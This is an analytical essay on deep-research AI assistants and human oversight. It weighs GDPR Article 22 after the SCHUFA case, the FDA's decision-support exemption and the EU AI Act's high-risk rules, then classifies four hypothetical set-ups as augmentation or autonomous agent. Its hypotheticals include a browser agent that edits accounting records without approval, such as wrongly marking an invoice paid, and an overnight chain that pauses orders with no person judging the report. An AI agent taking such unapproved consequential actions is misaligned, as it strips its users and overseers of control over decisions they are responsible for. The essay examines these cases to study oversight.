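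A researcher who invents a source may lose their job, so they also have a personal reason to get things right. The assistant has no job to lose, so that pressure falls on whoever passes the report on. This can work if that person knows they are responsible for checking it. Deloitte's client could reasonably assume that somebody at the firm had read the works cited in its report.

Errors are also more likely to be shared when many readers use the same assistant. Suppose ten ministries each employ a researcher who has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing an important study. It is almost impossible for all ten to miss it. If the ministries all use the same assistant with the same 5 per cent chance, and it fails in the same way for each of them, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of them will hear of the study. The real difference is smaller, because human researchers share blind spots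 too and the assistant's runs vary, but it still matters to a government that treats agreement between ministries as confirmation.

The comparison is weakest on learning. After a week in the archives, the researcher knows the subject. The minister can ask which documents seemed doubtful, bring the researcher to a meeting, or consult the researcher again a year later when the question comes back up. An assistant can answer follow-up questions too, but if nobody reads its report closely, nobody in the ministry learns the subject. The ministry then has less expertise for judging the next report.

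## How law decides whether a person or a system made the decision

A minister who signs a recommendation without reading the reasons has still formally made the decision. Courts and regulators sometimes have to determine whether the person or the system actually decided, because people have rights against automated decisions and some software makers' duties depend on how much their product decides. They have developed tests for this in European data protection law, in American rules on software that advises doctors, and in the EU's AI Act.

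### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

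The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since one company could do the calculation and another could make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German agency, predicts whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

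The judges applied three conditions. There had to be a "decision", which they read broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision had to rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring did. It also had to affect the person significantly, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

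They also considered what would follow if they treated the score as only a preparatory act. With the work divided between two companies, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either. She could not have demanded one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything, and the lender could not have explained the score, because lenders generally don't have that information.

### A report the manager always follows

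Suppose a recruitment agency uses a deep-research assistant to investigate job applicants. Each report ends with a recommendation, and the manager rejects almost every applicant who gets a negative one. The assistant evaluates applicants automatically and the manager draws strongly on the results, so under the reasoning in SCHUFA, producing the report could itself be the decision. The agency would then need one of the three legal grounds and would owe applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved". It would struggle to provide that information if it had kept only the finished reports and not the history of the runs.

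The case is less clear if the employer runs the assistant itself. No second company is withholding an explanation, so part of the judges' reasoning no longer applies. An applicant would have to argue that the manager's approval added nothing and the decision was therefore solely automated. The judgment helps that argument by giving so much weight to reliance, but it doesn't settle the question.

A report could also help the employer's case more than a score would, because a manager can read its reasons, follow its citations and disagree, whereas a bank that receives a single number has little to examine. If the report sets out evidence for and against an applicant without making a recommendation, it is harder to say what the manager followed.

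Many of the unread reports discussed so far would fall outside Article 22, because it protects individuals. Managers who order the wrong chips because of a bad report have not infringed anyone's rights under it. The same is true of a ministry that adopts a report's view of port strikes, unless that leads to a decision about a particular person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so the text quoted in the judgment may no longer be current.

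### Whether a doctor could check the advice

American law makes more of the reader's chance to examine the reasons. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which takes it out of device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software must meet four criteria:

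- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on them.

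The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and made a minor correction to a revision issued on 6 January. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington found that it kept many existing policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The guidance isn't binding, although the statute is. Under the guidance, software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific directive instead of options to consider. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

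Two of the guidance's examples resemble a research assistant. Both programs, one for cancer and one for depression, search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a particular patient. The cancer program qualifies for the exemption because it describes how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and shows the doctor which ones best match the patient. The depression program doesn't qualify because the doctor can't get the full reports and doesn't know which studies best match the patient.

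A cited report could therefore pass, but citations alone would not be enough. Suppose a company sells cancer specialists an assistant that compares treatments. If its citations lead to papers behind a paywall, the doctor may be no better off than the user of the depression program. The report would also have to include the assistant's reasons for choosing those studies and list anything missing from the patient's record. The FDA expects the underlying information to be reliable and to omit nothing material. An assistant that cites Reddit or misses important work, as OpenAI's and Google's did in the test on African language technology, would have difficulty meeting that standard.

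The doctor also needs enough time to review the advice. The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review advice on an urgent decision, partly because of automation bias. Even without an emergency, a doctor with 15 minutes can check only five claims if each takes three minutes. In its guidance, the FDA recommends putting the most important information first and avoiding overload, so a short report that identifies the few claims its advice depends on has a stronger case for allowing independent review than one with 80 citations.

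The exemption depends on what the software enables the doctor to do, so a product stays exempt even if a doctor never opens a source. If a product loses the exemption, the FDA can regulate it, but that doesn't mean the product made the diagnosis. The test leaves out many research assistants, because a general product is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Software that advises patients instead of professionals can't use this exemption.

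### General information or advice on the case

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, public benefits, border control and the courts. Under Article 6(3), a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk, provided the system does only certain limited work, such as "a preparatory task" that comes before somebody's assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so the recruitment agency's assistant would not qualify.

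The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat a system's work as preparatory if it gives an official general information, such as the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim, but not if it evaluates the claim or recommends what to do about it. For judges, a tool that finds case law by keyword is generally acceptable, while one that suggests precedents from the facts of a case, or draws legal conclusions from several sources, is likely to be high-risk. A deep-research assistant built for judges would usually be in the second group because, unlike a search engine, it interprets and combines sources.

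Putting a person in charge doesn't change the classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't alter a system's purpose, and says a provider can't obtain an exemption just by requiring someone to approve the output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) concludes that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". The person's role can only help show that the system's task is limited.

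Under the draft, the European Commission would also classify several systems as a single combination if they jointly influence a decision about an individual. An assistant that looks up benefits law might be exempt on its own, but not when a benefits office's AI agent uses its reports to recommend which claims to refuse.

General-purpose products could also be high-risk. Under the draft, if a provider promotes its system for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those count as intended. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A customer can also take on a provider's duties, for instance by adapting a general assistant to screen job applicants.

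Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also addresses automation bias, particularly in systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. General warnings have done little to change how people use AI advice, so a provider that relied on a warning label would have a weak case for calling the oversight effective.

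Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July. For AI in regulated products, such as safety components, the new date is 2 August 2028. The guidelines are not binding, and in September the European Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still called them a draft.

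### Where the tests agree

| Test | What the answer depends on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether the recipient draws strongly on the output | How often the recipient follows it |
| FDA exemption | Whether a professional can review the reasons | What the software and its labelling provide |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | Whether the output is general information or advice on the case | The provider's account of the intended use |

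All three tests require that a person have a real chance of reaching a different result, not just a formal right to the last word. None of the tests depends directly on how long the assistant runs or how many searches it does. They are also stricter about recommendations on a particular case than about general information, a distinction that roughly matches the boundary between analysis and choice in the four-function model of automation.

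Only the SCHUFA test, though, depended on what recipients actually did. The FDA's test is largely about design, because the software has to supply the material for a review. The AI Act's classification starts from the provider's stated purpose for the system. The tests can therefore give different results for the same report. If a hospital's doctors always follow well-documented advice without opening the sources, the software could keep its FDA exemption while its output counted as an automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. A recruitment tool whose advice managers often reject could be high-risk under the AI Act and still fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

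### Review that exists only on paper

A regulator has to find out what happens inside an organisation to know whether a manager really decides. The judges in SCHUFA did not have to investigate this themselves, since they relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An inspector visiting an employer, by contrast, may find only a log in which a manager has approved every report.

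Even an accurate log is hard to interpret. If one report in 20 has a serious error, a careful manager who catches four in five such errors and otherwise agrees with the reports will overrule 4 reports in 100. Over 20 reports, the chance of never overruling one is 0.96²⁰, about 44 per cent, so the manager's log will often look the same as that of one who reads nothing. The inspector would need 74 reports for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the careful manager disagree at least once. An employer who knew that inspectors counted disagreements could also tell managers to reverse a few recommendations at random.

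Documents that suggest human review are easy to produce. A company can add a box marked "reviewed", and a maker of medical software can link to studies that no doctor has time to read. Under the AI Act, providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. The European Commission says they must document the assessment and register the system, and that authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These powers discourage false claims about a product's purpose, but they don't show whether users read its reports.

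A better check would be to give managers test reports with planted errors, much as *DeepFact* hid test claims among real ones. In ten such reports, the careful manager would catch about eight errors and the one who reads nothing would catch none. The employer would have to cooperate, and managers who expected a test might read more carefully than usual. The results would still be better evidence of a manager's power to reach a different result than a year of signatures.

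## Four set-ups classified step by step

The legal tests depend on whether a person had a real chance of reaching a different result. The same criterion helps classify research assistants, but it can't settle every case, because an agent may send an email before there is a report for anyone to review. Classifying a set-up therefore requires checking both what the system could do during the run and who read the result.

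### Five questions in order

1. Who started the run and set its goal?
2. What could the system change outside the conversation without a person approving the change?
3. Did someone able to reach a different conclusion review the report before a person or program acted on it?
4. How many of the decisions in the run did nobody see?
5. Could the reader defend the result without the report in front of them?

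The verdict depends on the answers about write access and review. If the system can make a consequential change that no person has approved, the set-up is an autonomous agent. A consequential change is one that is hard to undo or that other people will rely on, such as an edit to a company's accounts. Saving a copy of the report doesn't count. If the system can't make such a change, the set-up is augmentation, provided there is a real review. Without one, the assistant has in effect made the decision, and the set-up works as an autonomous agent even if the assistant has very little agency.

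Who started the run and how many decisions went unseen only raise or lower the concern. Asking whether the reader can defend the result checks whether they really reviewed it. A reader who can't explain why the conclusion follows, or what evidence would have changed it, could not have reached a different one, so the answer to the question about review becomes no.

None of the five would work alone. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that OpenAI's dots are agents that can review a user's connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. Suppose a dot finds a new court judgment that affects a lawyer's case, and she reads it before changing her argument. No person started that research, but she evaluated what it found. Write access can also be misleading. Mistral's agent, Work, can send email, but according to Mistral's *Safety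 and approvals*, it stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, so a user who reads those requests properly is still in charge.

Review cannot be the only criterion when the system has already acted. If an assistant submits a form halfway through a run, even the most careful reading of its report comes too late to stop the submission. Ranking runs by the number of unseen decisions would put a 240-decision run that someone checks thoroughly below a single unapproved payment to the wrong supplier. A manager who studies the reasons for a contract after an agent has signed it may defend it very well despite having had no part in the decision.

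These cases also explain why the questions come in this order. Who started the run comes first because an investigator can usually find it in a log and use it to tell whether there is an obvious reviewer. Write access comes before review because changes can take effect before the report exists. The number of unseen decisions comes after review because it indicates how much a reviewer has to look for, so it matters most once there is a reviewer. Whether readers can defend a result comes last because they have to finish reading before anyone can test it.

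### The four verdicts

The table applies the questions to four hypothetical users of current products. The decision counts use the earlier estimate of three decisions per search.

| Question | Lawyer who checks every citation | Employee who pastes the report into a memo | Browser agent in the user's accounts | Overnight run for another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | The lawyer | The employee | The user | A timer |
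| What could it change unapproved? | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly accounting records | Nothing itself, but the next agent can pause orders |
| Real review before action? | Yes | No | Not of every edit | No |
| Unseen decisions | Many, though a history shows part of the run | About 240 | The choices behind each unapproved edit | Up to 480 a night |
| Could the reader defend it? | Yes | No | Only after checking the records | No person reads it |
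| Verdict | Augmentation | Autonomous agent with little agency | Autonomous agent | Autonomous agent |

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a client can end a lease early. She uses deep research in ChatGPT, which OpenAI keeps read-only. She edits the proposed plan and limits the search to the websites of the courts and the legislature. When the report arrives, she opens every citation, which could take most of a working day, and reads the judgments until she can argue the point herself.

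She could miss a judgment that the report left out, perhaps because her own list of websites excluded it. A separate search for cases against her client would reduce that risk. If she skips it, her advice may be wrong, but the set-up is still augmentation because she weighed the evidence and could have rejected the conclusion.

**The employee.** ChatGPT and the Gemini app both show a plan first, and Gemini users must click "Start research", according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. An employee is therefore more likely to get a one-shot run from an in-house tool built on Google's developer version with default settings.

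Suppose the employee asks which of three payroll firms to hire, copies the answer into a memo and sends it to a director, who signs. The director assumes that the employee compared the firms, but only the assistant did. The assistant can't hire anybody, so the harm is limited to what people do with the memo. The verdict also depends on somebody using the memo, because nobody has handed over a decision while it sits unread.

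OpenAI advises users to re-check citations if they share a report externally. This employee shared it only with a colleague, but the memo determined which firm the company hired.

**The browser agent.** OpenAI has withdrawn the agent mode it added to ChatGPT in 2025, and its *ChatGPT agent* page directs people to ChatGPT Work instead. Work has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and can click, fill in forms and use websites where the user has signed in. It can keep working after the user closes their own computer, and a sign-in lasts for later tasks until it expires. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tasks such as reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software.

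By default, the agent asks before it visits a new website. It should also ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment. OpenAI gives the examples of confirming a booking and making a payment. It does not list marking an invoice as paid, so the agent may have to judge whether that edit needs approval. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may struggle to identify consequential actions reliably. If it wrongly marks a £4,000 invoice as paid, the business may stop chasing the customer before anyone checks the books.

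The same request can also go through a connected app, because ChatGPT chooses between the app and the browser. For apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* does list editing a record among the actions that may need additional review. The approval requests the user sees may therefore depend on whether ChatGPT chose the app or the browser. The set-up is an autonomous agent whenever it can edit records without asking, and augmentation only if the user examines each edit first.

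Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, gets a similar classification at one of its default settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, it approves its own actions in the side panel that runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, unless the user chooses otherwise. Claude checks each action for dangers such as data leaks and hidden instructions, but no person makes this check, and it could easily miss an invoice matched to the wrong customer.

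**The overnight run.** Suppose a program asks Google's Deep Research Max for a report on a supplier's finances every night and passes the report to a purchasing agent that can pause orders. The research assistant only reads, but the purchasing agent acts on its findings, and no person ever judges them. Over a year, the runs could include 175,200 decisions that nobody sees.

Haas and Tadepalli also describe a nightly job, but theirs delivers reports to a team of analysts, so it could be augmentation. To classify a chain like this, an investigator has to follow the report until it reaches a person who judges it or a program that acts on it. An investigator who stops at the research assistant could mistake the most autonomous of the four set-ups for a harmless reading tool.

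### Changing one thing at a time

| Starting point | One change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Accepts the plan unread but still checks the report | Augmentation, with more risk of answering the wrong question |
| Lawyer | A dot starts the research | Augmentation |
| Lawyer | The assistant can email the client without asking | Autonomous agent |
| Lawyer | Files the conclusion without judging it | Autonomous agent |
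| Employee | Has to click to approve a plan | Autonomous agent |
| Employee | The director tests the claims that the choice depends on | Augmentation |
| Browser agent | The user approves every website | Autonomous agent |
| Browser agent | The user compares each edit with its invoice before approving it | Augmentation |
| Overnight run | A person submits the request each evening | Autonomous agent |
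| Overnight run | An analyst judges the report and decides whether to pause orders | Augmentation |

A set-up's classification changes only if the assistant takes different actions without approval or the human review changes. If the lawyer's assistant ran for twice as long, she would have more to check, but she would still make the decisions.

A setting that appears to add human review may not do so. In Google's sample code for plan review, the program automatically approves the plan with the fixed message "Plan looks good!" The sample is only meant to show how the feature works, but if a company copied it into the overnight job, nobody would review the plans even though plan review was switched on.

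Requiring the user to approve each edit has the same weakness. If the browser agent proposes 200 edits and the user spends 30 seconds comparing each with its invoice, the job takes 100 minutes. At three seconds each, it takes ten minutes, and the user is probably approving edits without checking them. The log contains 200 approvals in both cases, but the agent is an augmentation tool only when the user checks the edits.

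### Three objections

A label that depends on use can still be useful to developers and funders, who have to decide before anyone uses the product. They can't know which lawyers will check their citations, but they can find out which set-ups the product permits, which one its defaults produce, and whether it can make a consequential change without approval. They can also use the logs of similar products to estimate how often people will review its reports.

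A funder can also compare grants without labelling the product. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant for decisions, and 50 of them review its reports properly. A grant to display the supporting passage beside each claim might raise that number to 150. A grant to pass reports straight to other agents would mostly add runs that nobody reviews. The funder has to estimate each effect and may get it wrong, but a permanent label on the product would not improve the estimates.

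A permanent label would also go out of date quickly. In an earlier version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. Notebookcheck reported that the browser began handling sites with a login shortly after OpenAI's documentation had ruled that out. The browser kept its name but gained access to users' accounts. Even before that, it could ask businesses for quotes through public forms, so it already had some write access.

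The objection is stronger for a regulator, because a rule has to apply on the day a product goes on sale, before there is any record of use. The practical choice is to base the rule on unapproved changes, which an inspector can test for, and to require the organisations that use the reports to review them. Such a rule would miss the employee's memo until somebody looked at how the company used it.

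A verdict covers only the set-up that somebody examined, so a maker can't call its product augmentation just because some careful user could check the results. A company that wants to describe its typical customer as augmented would have to show what typical customers do, for instance how often they open sources, reject conclusions or catch planted errors. Without such evidence, it is sensible to assume that nobody reviews the reports, since people seldom open sources in the published logs. If a regulator instead accepted the maker's description of an ideal user, critics could rightly complain that classification by use lets makers call anything augmentation.

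A graded scale, which some people would prefer to two boxes, suits some of the questions, because the number of unseen decisions and the share of claims that a reader checks are matters of degree. But adding the grades together can mislead. If each of the five questions is scored from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most autonomous, the lawyer who thoroughly checks research started by a dot might score 2 for the start, 2 for unseen decisions and 0 for everything else, a total of 4. A browser agent that makes one unapproved payment at its user's request might score 2 for write access and 0 elsewhere, if the user reads its report closely afterwards. The unapproved payment would then be rated half as autonomous as the research that the lawyer checked.

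A single scale of supervision avoids the adding, but different levels on it can carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money alone, at level 5, poses similar risks to one at level 4 that needs a simple approval to do so. The levels are still useful to a company deciding how closely to supervise its agents, but a ministry deciding whether a use needs sign-off has to draw a line. Under the procedure, that line falls where a machine's output takes effect without anyone judging it. Cases near the line remain hard, such as a director who checks three of the ten claims that matter.

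### What a developer can fix in advance

Developers have the most control over what the system can change. They can leave out write access, as OpenAI does in deep research, or require approval before every change, as Mistral does. They can also prohibit some actions. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, even if the user has chosen to skip all approvals. These prohibitions limit the damage the agent can do but don't change its classification, because it can still make other consequential changes.

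Defaults also determine how much effort it takes to give up control. OpenAI leaves "Allow all actions" out of the standard permission menus for a whole account or workspace, although it may be available for an individual app. A user who wants an unsupervised agent may therefore have to choose that setting app by app. Google could also turn on plan review and reasoning summaries by default in its developer version and let customers turn them off.

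Employers and their technical staff, who stand between the developer and the user, also make choices about how these tools work. According to OpenAI, a company's administrators can decide who may use an app, what it can do and when ChatGPT has to ask permission. OpenAI also sells workspace agents, which its *Workspace agents security overview* describes as shared agents that can work on schedules and take action across approved tools. Whoever builds one sets its approval rules, so the same product could end the overnight run with an analyst's decision or with an automatic pause in orders. Google can limit what its research agent does, but the company that connects it to a purchasing agent decides what happens to the report.

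The user still has to judge the result. A developer can put the evidence next to each claim, and an employer can allow time to read it and ask someone other than the author to question the conclusion. But neither can give the director the willingness to reject a well-written memo, or the lawyer the knowledge that an important case is missing.
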